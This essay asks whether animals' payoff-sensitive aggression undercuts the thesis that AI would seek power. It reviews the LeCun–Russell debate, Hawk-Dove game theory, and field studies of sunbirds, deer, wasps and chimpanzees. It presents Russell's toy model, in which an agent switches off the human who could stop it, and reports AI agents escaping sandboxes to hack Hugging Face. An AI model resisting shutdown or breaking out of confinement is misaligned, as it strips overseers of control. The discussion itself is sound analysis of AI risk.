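# Whether payoff-dependent animal aggression counts against instrumental convergence

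## The dispute and the two theories behind it

Animals sometimes fight over food, mates and territory. They fight more readily when the prize is valuable and they are likely to win, and they hold back when a fight would do them more harm than good. This pattern, called payoff-dependent aggression, has come up in the debate over whether a very capable artificial intelligence (AI) system would try to take power from humans, where power means the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. In the optimistic argument, some writers infer from animals' restraint that advanced AI would mostly cooperate with humans, avoid them or ignore them.

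The opposing theory is instrumental convergence, the thesis that some means, such as survival, resources and power, are useful for a very wide range of final goals. For example, a program whose only goal is to make money on the stock market would make more with extra capital, faster computers and nobody able to switch it off. People who worry about an AI takeover rely on this thesis because it does not require the machine to be hostile or ambitious. Whether animal behaviour counts against the thesis depends on how strong a claim it is and on why animals hold back from aggression.

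### Where the wish to dominate comes from

The dispute began over drives, which are inner urges towards a behaviour whether or not it brings any benefit. An old objection to stories of robot rebellion is that they attribute a human drive to machines. The psychologist Steven Pinker made this objection in 2018 in Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots*. He described intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and argued that the goal has to come from somewhere else. In humans, he said, reasoning comes with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources because humans are a product of natural selection, which is competitive. Engineers who design a mind from scratch need not include those goals. Pinker compared the fear of AI conquest to a fear that jet planes will swoop down and seize cattle because they fly better than eagles. He repeated the argument in an essay,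 *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, where he said the confusion came from mistaking one circuit in the brain of one primate species for the nature of intelligence itself.

In September 2019 the neuroscientist Tony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, made a similar argument in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They wrote that intelligence no more generates a drive for domination than horns do. In their account, people associate intelligence with dominance because it happened to help our primate ancestors gain social dominance, which helped them reproduce. They argued that AI systems never went through natural selection and never needed a survival instinct, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

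Zador and LeCun supported this with examples of other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in tightly cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males frequently fight for dominance. Orangutans are mostly solitary. The females do not seek dominance, and the males occasionally fight over access to females. Zador and LeCun concluded from such cases that seeking dominance is correlated with testosterone more than with intelligence.

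The comparison shows that an intelligent animal need not be domineering, since nobody supposes that bull elephants fight because they are more intelligent than cows. But Zador and LeCun also say that bulls fight because only the strongest get to mate. Testosterone may well be how a bull's body produces the fighting, but selection favored bodies that work this way because the winners got to mate. Cows have no such reward to gain, and they don't have these fights. The example therefore also ties dominance to payoffs.

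LeCun has held this position ever since. In 2023 he wrote that humans would remain the "apex species" even after AI surpasses them in every domain, and that the urge to dominate has nothing to do with intelligence. He said, according to The Decoder, that the smartest person in a company does not automatically become the boss. Later, as head of his own company, AMI Labs, he told an interviewer that people want to dominate because they are social animals who crave prestige, a remark ThePrint published.

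### The reply from usefulness

One can accept nearly all of this and still expect machines to seek power. Animals evolved a desire for territory because securing food and space helped them leave more offspring. An AI that never evolved would lack that desire, but money, computing power and not being switched off would still be useful to it, and a system able to plan could work that out.

LeCun received a short version of this reply on Facebook as soon as he posted the article. A transcript of the discussion circulates as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Elliot Olds, a commenter, gave the stock-market example and complained that LeCun had never addressed the point. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist known for his work on AI safety, then offered a toy Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of an agent choosing actions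 whose results depend partly on chance. The agent is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human has a small probability of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human.

If the human intervenes with probability *q* and nothing else can go wrong, an agent that leaves the button alone delivers the coffee with probability 1 − *q*, while an agent that presses it is certain to deliver the coffee. Pressing is therefore the best policy for any *q* above zero, even if the agent has no built-in hatred, ambition or survival instinct.

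Zador questioned whether disabling the human was optimal. He argued that a robot that is not omnipotent would have to consider retaliation, or other robots that people had built to protect themselves, while an omnipotent one could put a forcefield around its off switch. He added that killing other creatures is "not a particularly common solution in the natural world", and that humans overrate it because they do it so often. Russell replied that Zador had changed the problem and then objected to the solution, and that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the outcomes he wants to prevent.

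Both seem partly right. Russell's model shows, as he intended, that dangerous behaviour can arise without a dangerous drive. But it assumes that pressing the button has no drawback for the agent. Suppose instead that pressing it provokes retaliation which stops the coffee with probability *r*. The agent's goal is unchanged, but it now succeeds with probability 1 − *r* if it presses and 1 − *q* if it does not, so it should press only when *r* is smaller than *q*.

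LeCun himself argued instead that the robot has no reason to preserve itself once the coffee has arrived. He said designers would have to be very stupid to leave safeguards out of its objective, as stupid as carmakers who left out the brakes, and that if the safeguards failed, specialised machines could police the rogue ones. Russell replied with the example of Facebook, LeCun's own employer, which had maximised clicks for years and then stopped. LeCun cited this as proof that people can correct a bad objective, while Russell cited it as proof that competent people install bad objectives in systems that reach billions. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, suggested that the two camps might differ mainly in how much risk they would accept. LeCun and Zador, he said, might be content with a 99.9% chance of getting the objectives right, and Russell would not. In 2025, according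 to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, LeCun made his safeguards more specific by proposing hard-coded goals and guardrails, including empathy and subservience to humans, as the machine counterpart of animal instincts.

In the 2019 debate, he also argued that instrumental subgoals, meaning things an agent wants only as means to something else, are much weaker motives than hardwired objectives. Otherwise, he asked, why do non-social animals such as orangutans not try to dominate? This argument is weak because an animal that lives alone has few subordinates to gain and little use for them, so we would expect it to seek little dominance if dominance is a means to something else.

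LeCun's most recent comments are also hard to reconcile with his conclusion. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, when they were supposed to be confined to sandboxes, which are closed computing environments. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the sandboxes were leaky and that the agents were "doing exactly what they’ve been asked to do". He meant this as reassurance, since people can fix leaky sandboxes. But agents that break into another company's systems while doing an assigned task, with no urge to conquer anything, are close to what Olds and Russell had described seven years earlier.

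### The rejoinder and the question it leaves

Zador's aside about the natural world points to a better objection than the one about drives. Even if the usefulness of power is what matters, animals have been selected for whatever is useful for hundreds of millions of years, and many have real urges to compete, yet they fight only when they stand to gain more than they lose. Kiel Brennan-Marquez builds a full argument on this observation in *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?*, claiming that powerful agents with conflicting goals in nature mostly end up cooperating, avoiding each other or ignoring each other, because conflict would usually leave them worse off. If animals are this restrained after such a long history of competition, it is not obvious why a machine should be less so.

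Defenders of instrumental convergence can reply that they expect this kind of restraint, because declining a losing fight is useful to the animal. Whether this reply works depends on which version of the thesis they hold. On the unconditional version, intelligent agents seek power even when doing so harms them, so every prudent retreat by an animal is evidence against it. On the conditional version, an agent seeks power when this beats its alternatives, which is consistent with these retreats. But the conditional version leaves open whether seizing power would serve an AI better than its alternatives, and observing animals cannot settle that.

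An answer needs an account of why fighting among animals follows the payoffs at all. The standard one comes from evolutionary game theory.

### The Hawk-Dove game

Many animals with dangerous weapons fight their own kind in ways that seldom do serious harm. Biologists used to explain this restraint as being for the good of the species, which would suffer if every contest were a fight to the death. Maynard Smith and Price (1973) objected in *The Logic of Animal Conflict* that selection acting on whole groups is effective only in rather special circumstances, so restraint probably had to benefit the individual as well. To test whether it could, they introduced the evolutionarily stable strategy. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once most of a population follows it, no rare mutant with a different strategy would leave more offspring.

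Their own model had five strategies. The version that textbooks teach has two, and Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, set it out in a few lines. Two animals of one species want the same thing. A Hawk escalates, and goes on fighting until it is injured or its opponent retreats. A Dove makes threatening displays but retreats if its opponent escalates. Winning is worth V and an injury costs C, both in units of expected offspring. (Maynard Smith and Parker write D for the injury.) The payoff to each type depends on whom it meets:

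| | Meets a Hawk | Meets a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk receives** | (V − C)/2 | V |
| **Dove receives** | 0 | V/2 |

Two Hawks are evenly matched, so each has an equal chance of gaining V or losing C. A Hawk that meets a Dove gains V, and the Dove leaves without losing anything. Two Doves display at each other until one gives up, and each wins half the time.

When the loss from injury (C) exceeds the value of the prize (V), neither an all-Dove nor an all-Hawk population is stable. A single Hawk among Doves gets V from every contest, while the Doves average V/2. In an all-Hawk population, each Hawk averages (V − C)/2, which is negative, so a single Dove does better by getting zero. The population must therefore settle at a mix of Hawks and Doves.

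To find out where, let *p* be the share of Hawks. The average payoffs are

Hawk: *p*(V − C)/2 + (1 − *p*)V

Dove: (1 − *p*)V/2

The Hawk's average payoff minus the Dove's is (V − *p*C)/2, which is zero when *p* = V/C. Hawks increase when their share is below V/C and decline when it is above, so V/C is the stable share. In this simplest form of payoff-dependent aggression, the share of Hawks rises with the value of the prize and falls with the cost of injury.

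With V = 4 and C = 10, the stable share of Hawks is 40%. A Hawk then averages 0.4 × (−3) + 0.6 × 4 = 1.2, and a Dove averages 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so neither type does better. Only contests between two Hawks become real fights, and these make up 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of contests. If injuries were twice as harmful (C = 20), the share of Hawks would fall to 20% and the share of fights to 4%.

If V stays at 4 and C falls to 3, two Hawks that meet average (4 − 3)/2 = 0.5 each, which is still better than the zero a Dove gets against a Hawk. Against a Dove, a Hawk gets 4, while another Dove would get 2. Hawks do better against either opponent, so Doves die out and every contest becomes a fight. Everyone is worse off, since a population of Doves would have averaged 2, but such a population cannot keep Hawks out. Memorial University's *Evolutionary Game Theory* describes a C above V as the normal situation in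 nature, so the all-Hawk case should be unusual, but it follows from the same model with only C changed.

A stable share of 40% could mean that 40% of the animals always escalate, or that every animal escalates in 40% of its contests. To show that this mixed strategy is stable, Maynard Smith and Parker needed a second condition, because any mutant does exactly as well against the mixed strategy as that strategy does against itself. The mixed strategy must also do better against a mutant than the mutant does against its own kind. If the mutant escalates with probability *q*, the mixed strategy's advantage is (C/2)(V/C − *q*)², which is positive for every *q* except V/C.

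### What a retreat is worth, and who retreats

In the two-strategy game, a Dove that backs down loses nothing. Maynard Smith and Price had already simulated contests in which an uninjured retreat scored 0, a win +60 and a serious injury −100. They ran 2,000 contests for each pairing of their five strategies. Hawks averaged −19.5 against other Hawks, while an animal that always fled at once averaged +19.5 against Hawks. The Retaliator strategy, which fights conventionally unless attacked and then hits back, was evolutionarily stable.

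Changing the simulation's numbers changes which strategy does best. If retreating uninjured carries the same penalty as a serious injury, Hawk becomes the best strategy. This would describe an animal whose reproduction depends entirely on the one battle of its life. Raising the chance that a single dangerous move causes serious injury from 10% to 90% also makes Hawk stable, because striking first becomes an advantage. Raising the penalty for injury to −500, which suits a long-lived animal with many chances to mate, favours even more caution. In these simulations, restraint depends as much on what an animal can expect if it retreats as on the reward for winning and the harm from injury.

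The simple game also predicts too many fights. According to lecture notes from the University of Helsinki, escalated fights are less common in reality than the squared share of Hawks implies, because opponents are often unequal. Maynard Smith and Parker showed that when both animals can see some difference between them, such as which one got there first, a rule like "escalate if owner, retreat if interloper" can be stable. With V = 4 and C = 10, an interloper that breaks the rule and fights averages −3, whereas retreating would give it zero. When the animals differ in strength or in what they stand to gain, the one that is weaker or has less to gain will most likely give way. Only the loser holds back, and the winner takes the whole prize without a fight.

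None of this requires an animal to calculate anything. *Evolution and Theory of Games*, in the London Review of Books, quotes Maynard Smith's definition of a strategy as "a behavioural phenotype", a specification of what an animal will do in any situation it may meet. The animal inherits this rule. If the rule does badly, its bearers leave fewer offspring and the genes for it become rarer, so after enough generations the survivors behave as though they had weighed V against C. A snake that wrestles its rival without using its fangs need not have estimated the harm that biting could bring. A machine with no such ancestry would show the same sensitivity to payoffs only if its training had instilled it or if it could work out the payoffs for itself.

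## When animals fight and when they hold back

Aggression can depend on payoffs in three ways that are easy to confuse. Over many generations, selection can make one species more dangerous than another, as it has made male fig wasps far deadlier to each other than stags are. An individual can also change its behaviour with its circumstances, as when a bird guards its flowers in a dry season but not in a wet one. Finally, an animal can change course during a fight, for instance by leaving when its rival turns out to be stronger than it looked.

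The Hawk-Dove game works even if animals only follow inherited rules, so evidence that a species fights about as much as the model predicts doesn't show that its members weigh what they could gain or lose. To find out whether they do, we need studies of animals whose circumstances changed.

### Sunbirds and the price of nectar

The golden-winged sunbird feeds on nectar in the highlands of Kenya. Some males spend part of the day chasing other birds away from a patch of flowers, while others feed wherever they can and defend nothing. In 1975 the ornithologists Frank Gill and Larry Wolf published a study of the benefits and drawbacks of this defence. According to *Revisiting Gill and Wolf 1975* (Sridhar, 2020), they found that a territory was worth defending when nectar levels were low but not when nectar was plentiful.

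Gill told Sridhar that Jerram Brown's earlier papers were seminal. In 1964, Brown proposed that an animal will defend a resource only when it gains more than it loses, or more than it would gain by another tactic, such as scrambling for the resource. Few studies have measured both the gains and the losses. It is possible with nectar because both can be measured as energy.

The budget below uses figures from Gill's textbook, as reported in *The Cheapest Way To Go* (Birds Outside My Window, 2013). It compares two birds that need the same amount of food over eight hours. One feeds at undefended flowers, which other birds keep draining. The other keeps rivals away from its flowers, so they hold twice as much nectar and it needs only half the feeding time.

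| Activity | Bird without a territory | Bird with a territory |
|---|---|---|
| **Feeding (4 kJ an hour)** | 8 hours, 32 kJ | 4 hours, 16 kJ |
| **Chasing intruders (12.5 kJ an hour)** | none | 20 minutes, 4.2 kJ |
| **Sitting (1.7 kJ an hour)** | none | 3 hours 40 minutes, 6.2 kJ |
| **Total** | 32 kJ | 26.4 kJ |

The territory owner saves 5.6 kJ, although chasing is by far the most expensive thing it does. (The blog gives the saving as 6 kJ because of a small slip in the figure for chasing.)

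The same figures also show when the bird should stop. An hour of chasing uses 10.8 kJ more than an hour of sitting, while an hour of feeding uses only 2.3 kJ more. Chasing is therefore worthwhile only if each minute of it saves the bird at least 4.7 minutes of feeding. Twenty minutes of chasing has to save at least 94 minutes of feeding, and in this example it saves four hours. If more intruders arrive and the bird has to chase for more than about 51 minutes to save the same four hours, it would do better to give up the territory.

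Defence can also stop being worthwhile when food is abundant, because a bird can eat well without a territory. Suppose that after heavy rain every flower, inside the territory and outside it, holds four times as much nectar. A bird can now feed itself in two hours at open flowers or in one hour at defended ones. Twenty minutes of chasing saves only an hour of feeding, and the owner ends the day about 1.3 kJ worse off than a bird that defends nothing.

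Fieldwork at the same sites fits this reasoning fairly well. In the dry summer of 1973, flowers were scarce, and some of the sunbirds that gathered at the remaining blooms were strongly territorial. In 1975, a wetter year, the birds generally did not defend the flowers. For a 1979 follow-up, *Nectar Loss by Golden-Winged Sunbirds to Competitors*, Gill and Wolf marked up to 100 flower heads at a time and recorded every visitor for four hours in the morning. From this they estimated how much nectar each bird had lost to others that fed there first.

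Territorial males lost about 8% of their potential nectar to competitors, while males without territories lost at least 36% and possibly as much as 46%. To make up for these losses, territorial males had to feed for 17% longer each day and the others for 72% longer. The territorial males' advantage came from keeping rivals out rather than from having better flowers. If no other bird had fed there first, they would have found 3.9 microlitres of nectar per flower, compared with 4.4 for males without territories. They actually got 3.5 microlitres per flower, compared with 2.7 for the others.

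Most of the data on territorial males came from 1973 and most of the data on the others from 1975, so some of the difference may reflect the year. But the details suggest that the birds were responding to what they stood to gain and whom they faced. Owners' intakes were lowest, below 2 microlitres per flower, just before they abandoned their territories. Owners drove off the smaller malachite and variable sunbirds fairly easily. The bronzy sunbird is larger and dominates the golden-winged. One day a male bronzy entered a territory, fed briefly without interference, and took 4.5% of the owner's potential nectar.

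### Stags and the judging of rivals

A sunbird defending its flowers mostly risks wasting energy, but a red deer stag that fights another stag risks serious injury. The stag therefore has more reason to find out in advance whether he can win. During the autumn rut, a successful stag keeps a harem of females, and other stags challenge him. Tim Clutton-Brock and Steve Albon showed in 1979 that much of the contest takes place before any contact. The two stags roar at each other in turn. If the challenger doesn't leave, they may walk up and down side by side before they lock antlers.

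Roaring can settle a contest because it is tiring, so a stag in poor condition can't keep up with a strong one for long. To find out how fast the harem-holder can roar, the challenger has to roar at his own full rate, which tires him too. Reby and McComb later found that roars also carry cues to a stag's age and weight. The resonances of a roar depend on the length of the vocal tract, which limits how far a small stag can sound like a large one.

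Game theorists describe this kind of contest with the sequential assessment model. Each exchange gives both animals a better estimate of who is stronger, and each stage takes more effort or carries more risk than the one before. Scientific American's *What Are Animals Thinking when They Face Off?* explains that rivals that differ greatly in strength should settle the matter by display, while closely matched rivals should end up fighting. An animal in this model may start a contest that it would be unwise to finish, because the early stages help it judge whether to continue, with little effort or risk.

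Systematic observation of the larger deer during the rut shows that males fight regularly and that injuries are common. Stags settle contests with an obvious winner by roaring, but still fight over many of the rest. Clutton-Brock (1982), in *The functions of antlers*, used the evidence of regular fighting to answer several biologists who held that stags fight too rarely for antlers to have evolved as weapons. He also argued that even rare fights could favour costly weapons if the outcome strongly affected how many offspring a male had, as seems to happen in many mammals in which one male mates with several females.

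There is also some doubt about what animals learn during a contest. Biologists have often found that well-matched animals fight for longer, which could be evidence that each judges the other. The same pattern would appear if each animal ignored its rival and fought until it reached its own limit, because the fight would last until the weaker one gave up. Against an opponent of strength 10, a loser of strength 9 would last much longer than a loser of strength 2. Briffa and Elwood (2009), in *Difficulties remain in distinguishing between mutual and self-assessment in animal contests*, cautioned that the two explanations are still hard to tell apart.

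An animal that knows only its own limit still stops fighting when it is hurt or tired enough, but it will also waste effort on rivals it had no chance of beating. So when an animal gives up, we can infer that the fight had become too harmful or tiring for it, but not that it understood its chances of winning.

### How well animals judge the prize

In 2008, Gareth Arnott and Robert Elwood reviewed research on how animals respond to the value of a contested resource. Experiments often show that animals assess what they are fighting over and fight harder for better things, as theory predicts, and that this affects who wins. For example, females of the parasitic wasp *Eupelmus vuilleti* compete over the hosts in which they lay their eggs, and adjust how they fight to the host's value.

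This is better evidence that individuals adjust their behaviour than a comparison between species could be, because the wasps all belong to one species and only the prize differs. But such experiments usually show only that behaviour changes in the expected direction. An animal could pass that test and still fight much too hard or not hard enough. To rule that out, someone would have to work out how hard it should have fought, as one can for a sunbird.

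Some animals misjudge what a resource is worth. In *Accurate resource assessment requires experience in a territorial fish*, McCallum, Gulas and Balshine (2016) tested how the quality of a resource affects contests between round gobies and how the fish assess that quality. They concluded that gobies need experience to assess it accurately. A goby without that experience may fight hard for a poor resource or give up a good one.

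A weak animal sometimes bluffs a stronger one into giving up a prize it could have won. Being fooled now and then can still be better for the stronger animal than challenging every possible bluff, because a rival that isn't bluffing may fight back. Residents also usually win, even when they are weaker. This may be because a territory is worth more to an animal that already knows it, or because both sides follow a convention like the one Maynard Smith and Parker described.

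In all these cases the animal responds to cues such as size, sound, residence or past experience, often using only a small part of the information available to it. It makes mistakes when the cue doesn't predict the payoff.

### When it pays to fight to the death

Holding back makes sense for an animal that can expect future chances to reproduce. If a stag backs down today, he may find a harem that is easier to win next week, or be stronger next year. In *The evolution of fatal fighting* (1990), Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar modeled when animals should fight to the death instead, using a sequential assessment game in which a fight ends when one contestant gives up or dies. They found that one important factor was how valuable the contested resource was compared with the future.

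A much simpler calculation shows why. Let V be the value of the prize and F the value of the animal's future after this contest, both in expected offspring. If the animal leaves, it keeps F. If it fights to the death and wins with probability *p*, it gets both V and F, and if it loses it gets nothing. Fighting is better when

*p*(V + F) > F, or *p* > F/(V + F).

An animal whose future is worth nine times as much as the prize should fight to the death only if its chance of winning is above 90%. If the prize is worth nine times as much as the animal's future, any chance above 10% is enough.

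Many male fig wasps are wingless and mate inside the fig where they hatched. A wingless male can't fly off to find females elsewhere and is unlikely to get another chance to mate, so he has very little to lose by risking his life in a fight. Science News Explores' *Fighting ‘like an animal’ may not be what you expect* recommends dueling as a muscular stag and never as a wingless male fig wasp. The wasps use their jaws to cut off their rivals' limbs and heads.

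*Lethal Fighting in Nematodes Is Dependent on Developmental Pathway* lists the conditions that theory associates with fatal fights. The animals compete for something that largely determines how many offspring they will ever have, and their future prospects are poor compared with their present ones. The resource, which may be females, comes in compact, valuable clusters. Fatal fighting is especially likely if the competitors can't leave. Fig wasps meet all of these conditions. A short life alone would probably not be enough. Many adult mayflies live for a day or so, but the males gather in open swarms, where killing one rival would leave hundreds of others.

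Biologists knew about fig wasps before Enquist and Leimar built their model, so other animals provide a better test of the theory. Males of *Melittobia*, a wasp that develops as a parasite on other insects, compete under similar conditions and also decapitate each other. *Steinernema longicaudum*, a nematode worm only very distantly related to wasps, develops and reproduces inside an insect that it has killed. The males coil around each other, often causing injury or death. Nobody had reported lethal fighting in any nematode before this one, but the theory would lead us to expect it in a worm that lives enclosed with its mates. How likely the males are to kill also depends on the developmental route by which they reached adulthood, so the behaviour is not fixed for the whole species.

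Males of *Anastatus disparis*, another parasitic wasp, also fight to the death, but for slightly different reasons. Only one wasp develops in each host, so the males are not confined together. But the hosts lie in clumps, the males compete for females close to where they emerge, and each female mates only once. In the field a male lives five to eight days. *Male-male lethal combat in the quasi-gregarious parasitoid Anastatus disparis* suggests that a single mating may be such a large part of a male's lifetime reproductive success that the benefits of winning far outweigh the risk.

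Liu and Hao (2019) point out in *Effect of variation in objective resource value on extreme male combat* that these males fight even when no female is present. A male who removes a rival will have one fewer competitor if females emerge nearby in the next few days, so the fighting need not be an error or plain aggressiveness. The males could equally have inherited a rule to attack any male in sight, which does well on average but badly in particular cases. It would be hard to tell which explanation is right by watching them.

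High stakes also make it less useful to judge the rival. Moore (2008) notes that theory predicts that animals will fight without assessing their opponent when both the risks and the value of the resource are high. The inequality above shows why. If a male should fight whenever his chance of winning is better than 10%, learning that his rival is somewhat stronger will rarely change what he should do. In such a species, a male that attacked everyone would behave almost identically to one that calculated perfectly.

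### Chimpanzees and the imbalance of power

Chimpanzees can live for decades, so a healthy adult male may lose many years of life if he dies in a fight. Yet males from the same community patrol the edge of their range together and sometimes kill members of neighbouring communities.

A well-known explanation for killing between chimpanzee communities, which owes much to the primatologist Richard Wrangham, is an imbalance of power. Community members usually travel in smaller parties of changing size, so a large party of males sometimes meets a lone neighbour. They can kill him at very little risk to themselves, which means *p* in the inequality is close to 1. If an attacker has a 99% chance of coming through safely, the prize needs to be worth only a little over 1% of his future. Selection can therefore favour killing among long-lived animals when the risk is low, as well as among animals with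 almost no future, such as fig wasps.

The broadest evidence comes from *Lethal Aggression in Pan Is Better Explained by Adaptive Strategies* (Wilson, Boesch and colleagues, 2014), which uses records from 18 chimpanzee communities, observed for a combined 426 years, and four communities of bonobos, a closely related ape. It counts 152 killings by chimpanzees in 15 of the 18 communities. Researchers saw 58 of these, inferred 41 and only suspected the other 53, which the paper leaves out of most of its analysis.

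Males made up 92% of the attackers and 73% of the victims. In 62 of the 99 observed or inferred killings, the victim belonged to another community, a large share given how rarely communities meet. At one site, Kanyawara, chimpanzees encountered outsiders on only 1.9% of the days when researchers followed them, whereas they could have attacked members of their own community every day. In the 30 killings between communities where the numbers on both sides were known, the attackers outnumbered the defenders by a median of eight to one.

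Attackers most often killed infants that were still nursing. They sometimes took an infant from its mother and left her alive, though they seemed able to kill her too. Wilson and colleagues had expected infants to be the main targets, because they are the most vulnerable and because a mother who loses one may become fertile again sooner.

Watts and Mitani, in *Boundary Patrols and Intergroup Encounters in Wild Chimpanzees*, note that patrolling takes time and energy, means missing other opportunities, and carries some danger even for males who tend to attack only when they greatly outnumber their targets. They also raise the possibility of a collective action problem. If a patrol wins new land, a male who stayed at home shares in it, so each male might prefer to leave patrolling to others. A benefit to the community is therefore not enough to explain why any particular male goes.

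Aggression between communities kills 69 to 287 of every 100,000 chimpanzees a year, according to *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees*, which draws on nine communities in five populations. This is comparable to the rate of killings between groups among human hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers.

### Do humans cause the killing?

Some anthropologists deny that these killings are an evolved strategy. They argue that humans have disturbed the animals by cutting down forest, hunting, bringing in diseases and, at some research sites, handing out food. This food can draw many chimpanzees to one place and give them something unusually valuable to fight over. R. Brian Ferguson defended this view in a 2023 book. If he is right, we can learn little from the raids about what natural selection favours.

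Wilson and colleagues tested the two explanations against each other. If human disturbance causes the killing, it should be most common at sites where people have fed the chimpanzees, where the protected area is small, and where disturbance is high, and it should have become more frequent over the years. If killing is an evolved strategy, it should depend little on disturbance and be more common in the eastern populations and in communities with more adult males or a higher population density.

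The team compared 16 statistical models of the number of killings, each with a different mix of these factors. A model's weight is the probability that it is the best in the set. The highest-ranked model used only the number of males and the population density. Its weight was 0.40, which was 6.8 times the weight of the model with all three measures of human impact (0.059). The four highest-ranked models contained no human factors and had a combined weight of about 0.93.

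Individual sites show the same pattern. Chimpanzees killed most often at Ngogo in Uganda, where people had never fed them and the forest was relatively undisturbed. The team recorded no killings at Bossou in Guinea, the site humans had altered most. The rate of killing also did not rise over time once the team accounted for the growing number of communities under study.

With only 18 communities, though, the results depend on which data are included. Without Ngogo, only population density has a clear effect, and when the analysis includes the suspected killings, only the number of males does. The disturbance rating, supplied by each site's director, is a fairly rough measure. More males and denser populations could also lead to more killings because hostile parties meet more often. The models are therefore better evidence against human disturbance as the cause than evidence that killing benefits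 the attackers. The pattern of who killed whom is harder to attribute to disturbance, which gives no particular reason for attackers to be male, to choose outsiders, or to attack when they outnumber the victim eight to one.

In 92 years of observing bonobos, researchers recorded only one suspected killing, whereas at the chimpanzee rate there would have been about 33. Wilson and colleagues point out that bonobos and western chimpanzees are able to stay together more, which leaves fewer lone victims. The imbalance-of-power explanation would predict less killing under those conditions, although the difference in killing between western chimpanzees and bonobos was not statistically significant.

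Bonobos are not always gentler than chimpanzees. A March 2026 study of captive groups, *Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently*, found large differences in aggression between groups of the same species. Bonobos made up two of the three most aggressive groups and two of the three least aggressive. Captive groups have no neighbours to raid, so the study covers only ordinary squabbles. *Origins of violence*, a comparison across primates published the same month, reports that species with more mild aggression do not have a greater potential to kill. How often animals threaten and scuffle therefore seems a poor guide to whether they will kill when the conditions are right.

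### What the winners gained

None of this shows that the killers benefit. To find out whether they do, researchers have to follow a community long enough to see what happens after the killing. They have been at Ngogo since 1995. Between 1998 and 2008, the Ngogo chimpanzees killed 21 members of neighbouring groups, 13 of them in an area to the north-east. In 2009 the chimpanzees moved into that area. John Mitani, David Watts and Sylvia Amsler reported in 2010 that the move had enlarged the community's territory by 6.4 square kilometres, or 22%.

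Land matters to selection only if it leads to more surviving offspring. In *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression*, Wood, Watts and colleagues (2025) compared the three years before the expansion with three years starting in February 2010, which allowed for the eight-month chimpanzee pregnancy. Births rose from 15 to 37, and the probability that an infant would die before age three fell from 41% to 8%. At the later rates, a female who lived to 50 could expect 7.4 offspring to reach age three, compared with 2.2 at the earlier rates. The males shared this gain because they had fathered all the infants.

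The proportion of trees in fruit was no higher after the expansion, so Wood and colleagues ruled out a chance increase in fruit as the explanation. Infant deaths can also raise the birth rate, because a female who loses an infant becomes fertile again sooner, but they ruled this out because fewer infants were dying.

This is still a before-and-after comparison of one community, so some other change in those years could have contributed. The numbers are also small, and the estimate that infants had faced 5.7 times the risk of death before the expansion has a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 21.5. It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the land itself. Chimpanzees from other groups are a major cause of infant deaths, so having fewer and weaker neighbours may have protected the young directly. In either case, the killing seems to have benefited the community far more than the 22%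 gain in territory would suggest.

The Ngogo community later split, and one of the resulting groups attacked the other. According to UT Austin's *First Clearly Documented Split in World's Largest Known Chimpanzee Community*, two clusters within the community began to avoid each other in 2015, while the ranking of the males was changing and a year after the deaths of several males who may have held the community together. By 2018 they were separate groups with their own territories. *Lethal conflict after group fission in wild chimpanzees* (Sandel, He and colleagues, 2026) documents attacks through 2024 by the Western group on seven adult males and 17 infants of the Central group, some of them former companions.

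This case further weakens the argument from human disturbance. The only earlier report of such a split came from Gombe in Tanzania in the 1970s, where researchers had given the chimpanzees food, whereas nobody has ever fed the chimpanzees at Ngogo. The case fits the imbalance-of-power explanation less well, because the attackers came from the smaller group, which had 83 members to the other's 107. But a party of males needs to outnumber only the rivals it meets that day, and a smaller group that travels together can do so when the larger group has scattered.

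The chimpanzees probably do not foresee what their attacks will bring. In Yale Alumni Magazine's *Land grab*, Watts said that they look for opportunities to attack their neighbours, and that a group that expands its territory has more food and an easier life. But the researchers do not know how far the animals understand their own actions, and Watts was not convinced by comparisons with human warfare. At Ngogo, eleven years passed between the first killing and the move into new land. A male who joins an attack when his party is large and the victim is alone does not need to know that infants may survive a decade later because of it.

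## The optimistic argument from animal restraint

Sunbirds, stags and chimpanzees mostly compete with their own kind, but Brennan-Marquez, a law professor, draws mainly on relations between different species, where one side can be far more powerful than the other. He disputes the assumption, made by many writers, that a powerful AI system would use its power against people if it were misaligned, meaning that its goals differed from those its makers or users wanted it to have. His December 2022 essay *Cooperation, Avoidance, and Indifference*, listed in EA Forum's *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (2023), is named after the three outcomes he thinks are more likely.

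His argument has four steps:

1. Powerful agents with conflicting goals mostly settle into mutual benefit, avoidance or indifference.
2. They do so because destroying a rival usually costs more than the alternatives.
3. Greater capability makes cooperation and avoidance cheaper as well as destruction, so it gives no reason to expect more destruction.
4. Relations between humans and AI should therefore follow the past pattern.

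### Bees, jellyfish and plankton

Brennan-Marquez's main example of mutual benefit is bees. Humans could exterminate them but need them to pollinate crops, and so have a reason to protect them. He imagines learned bees in 10,000 BC worrying about humans' growing abilities. They would be right to see some danger, he says, but would overrate it if they overlooked what bees had to offer humans. He also describes Ethiopian wolves that walk among gelada monkeys without eating the young. The leading explanation is that the monkeys help the wolves find rodents, while the wolves keep other predators away.

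People's behavior toward jellyfish is an example of avoidance. Jellyfish sting people and people sometimes kill them, but a diver finds it easier to swim away from one than to rid the sea of them. Rival companies and criminal gangs often behave similarly, looking for new markets instead of putting all their resources into destroying each other. Avoidance in this sense can include some violence, as long as it does not escalate into catastrophe.

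Plankton illustrate indifference, which Brennan-Marquez considers the most plausible model for AI. Most people never think about plankton, and an AI far more capable than humans might pay us just as little attention.

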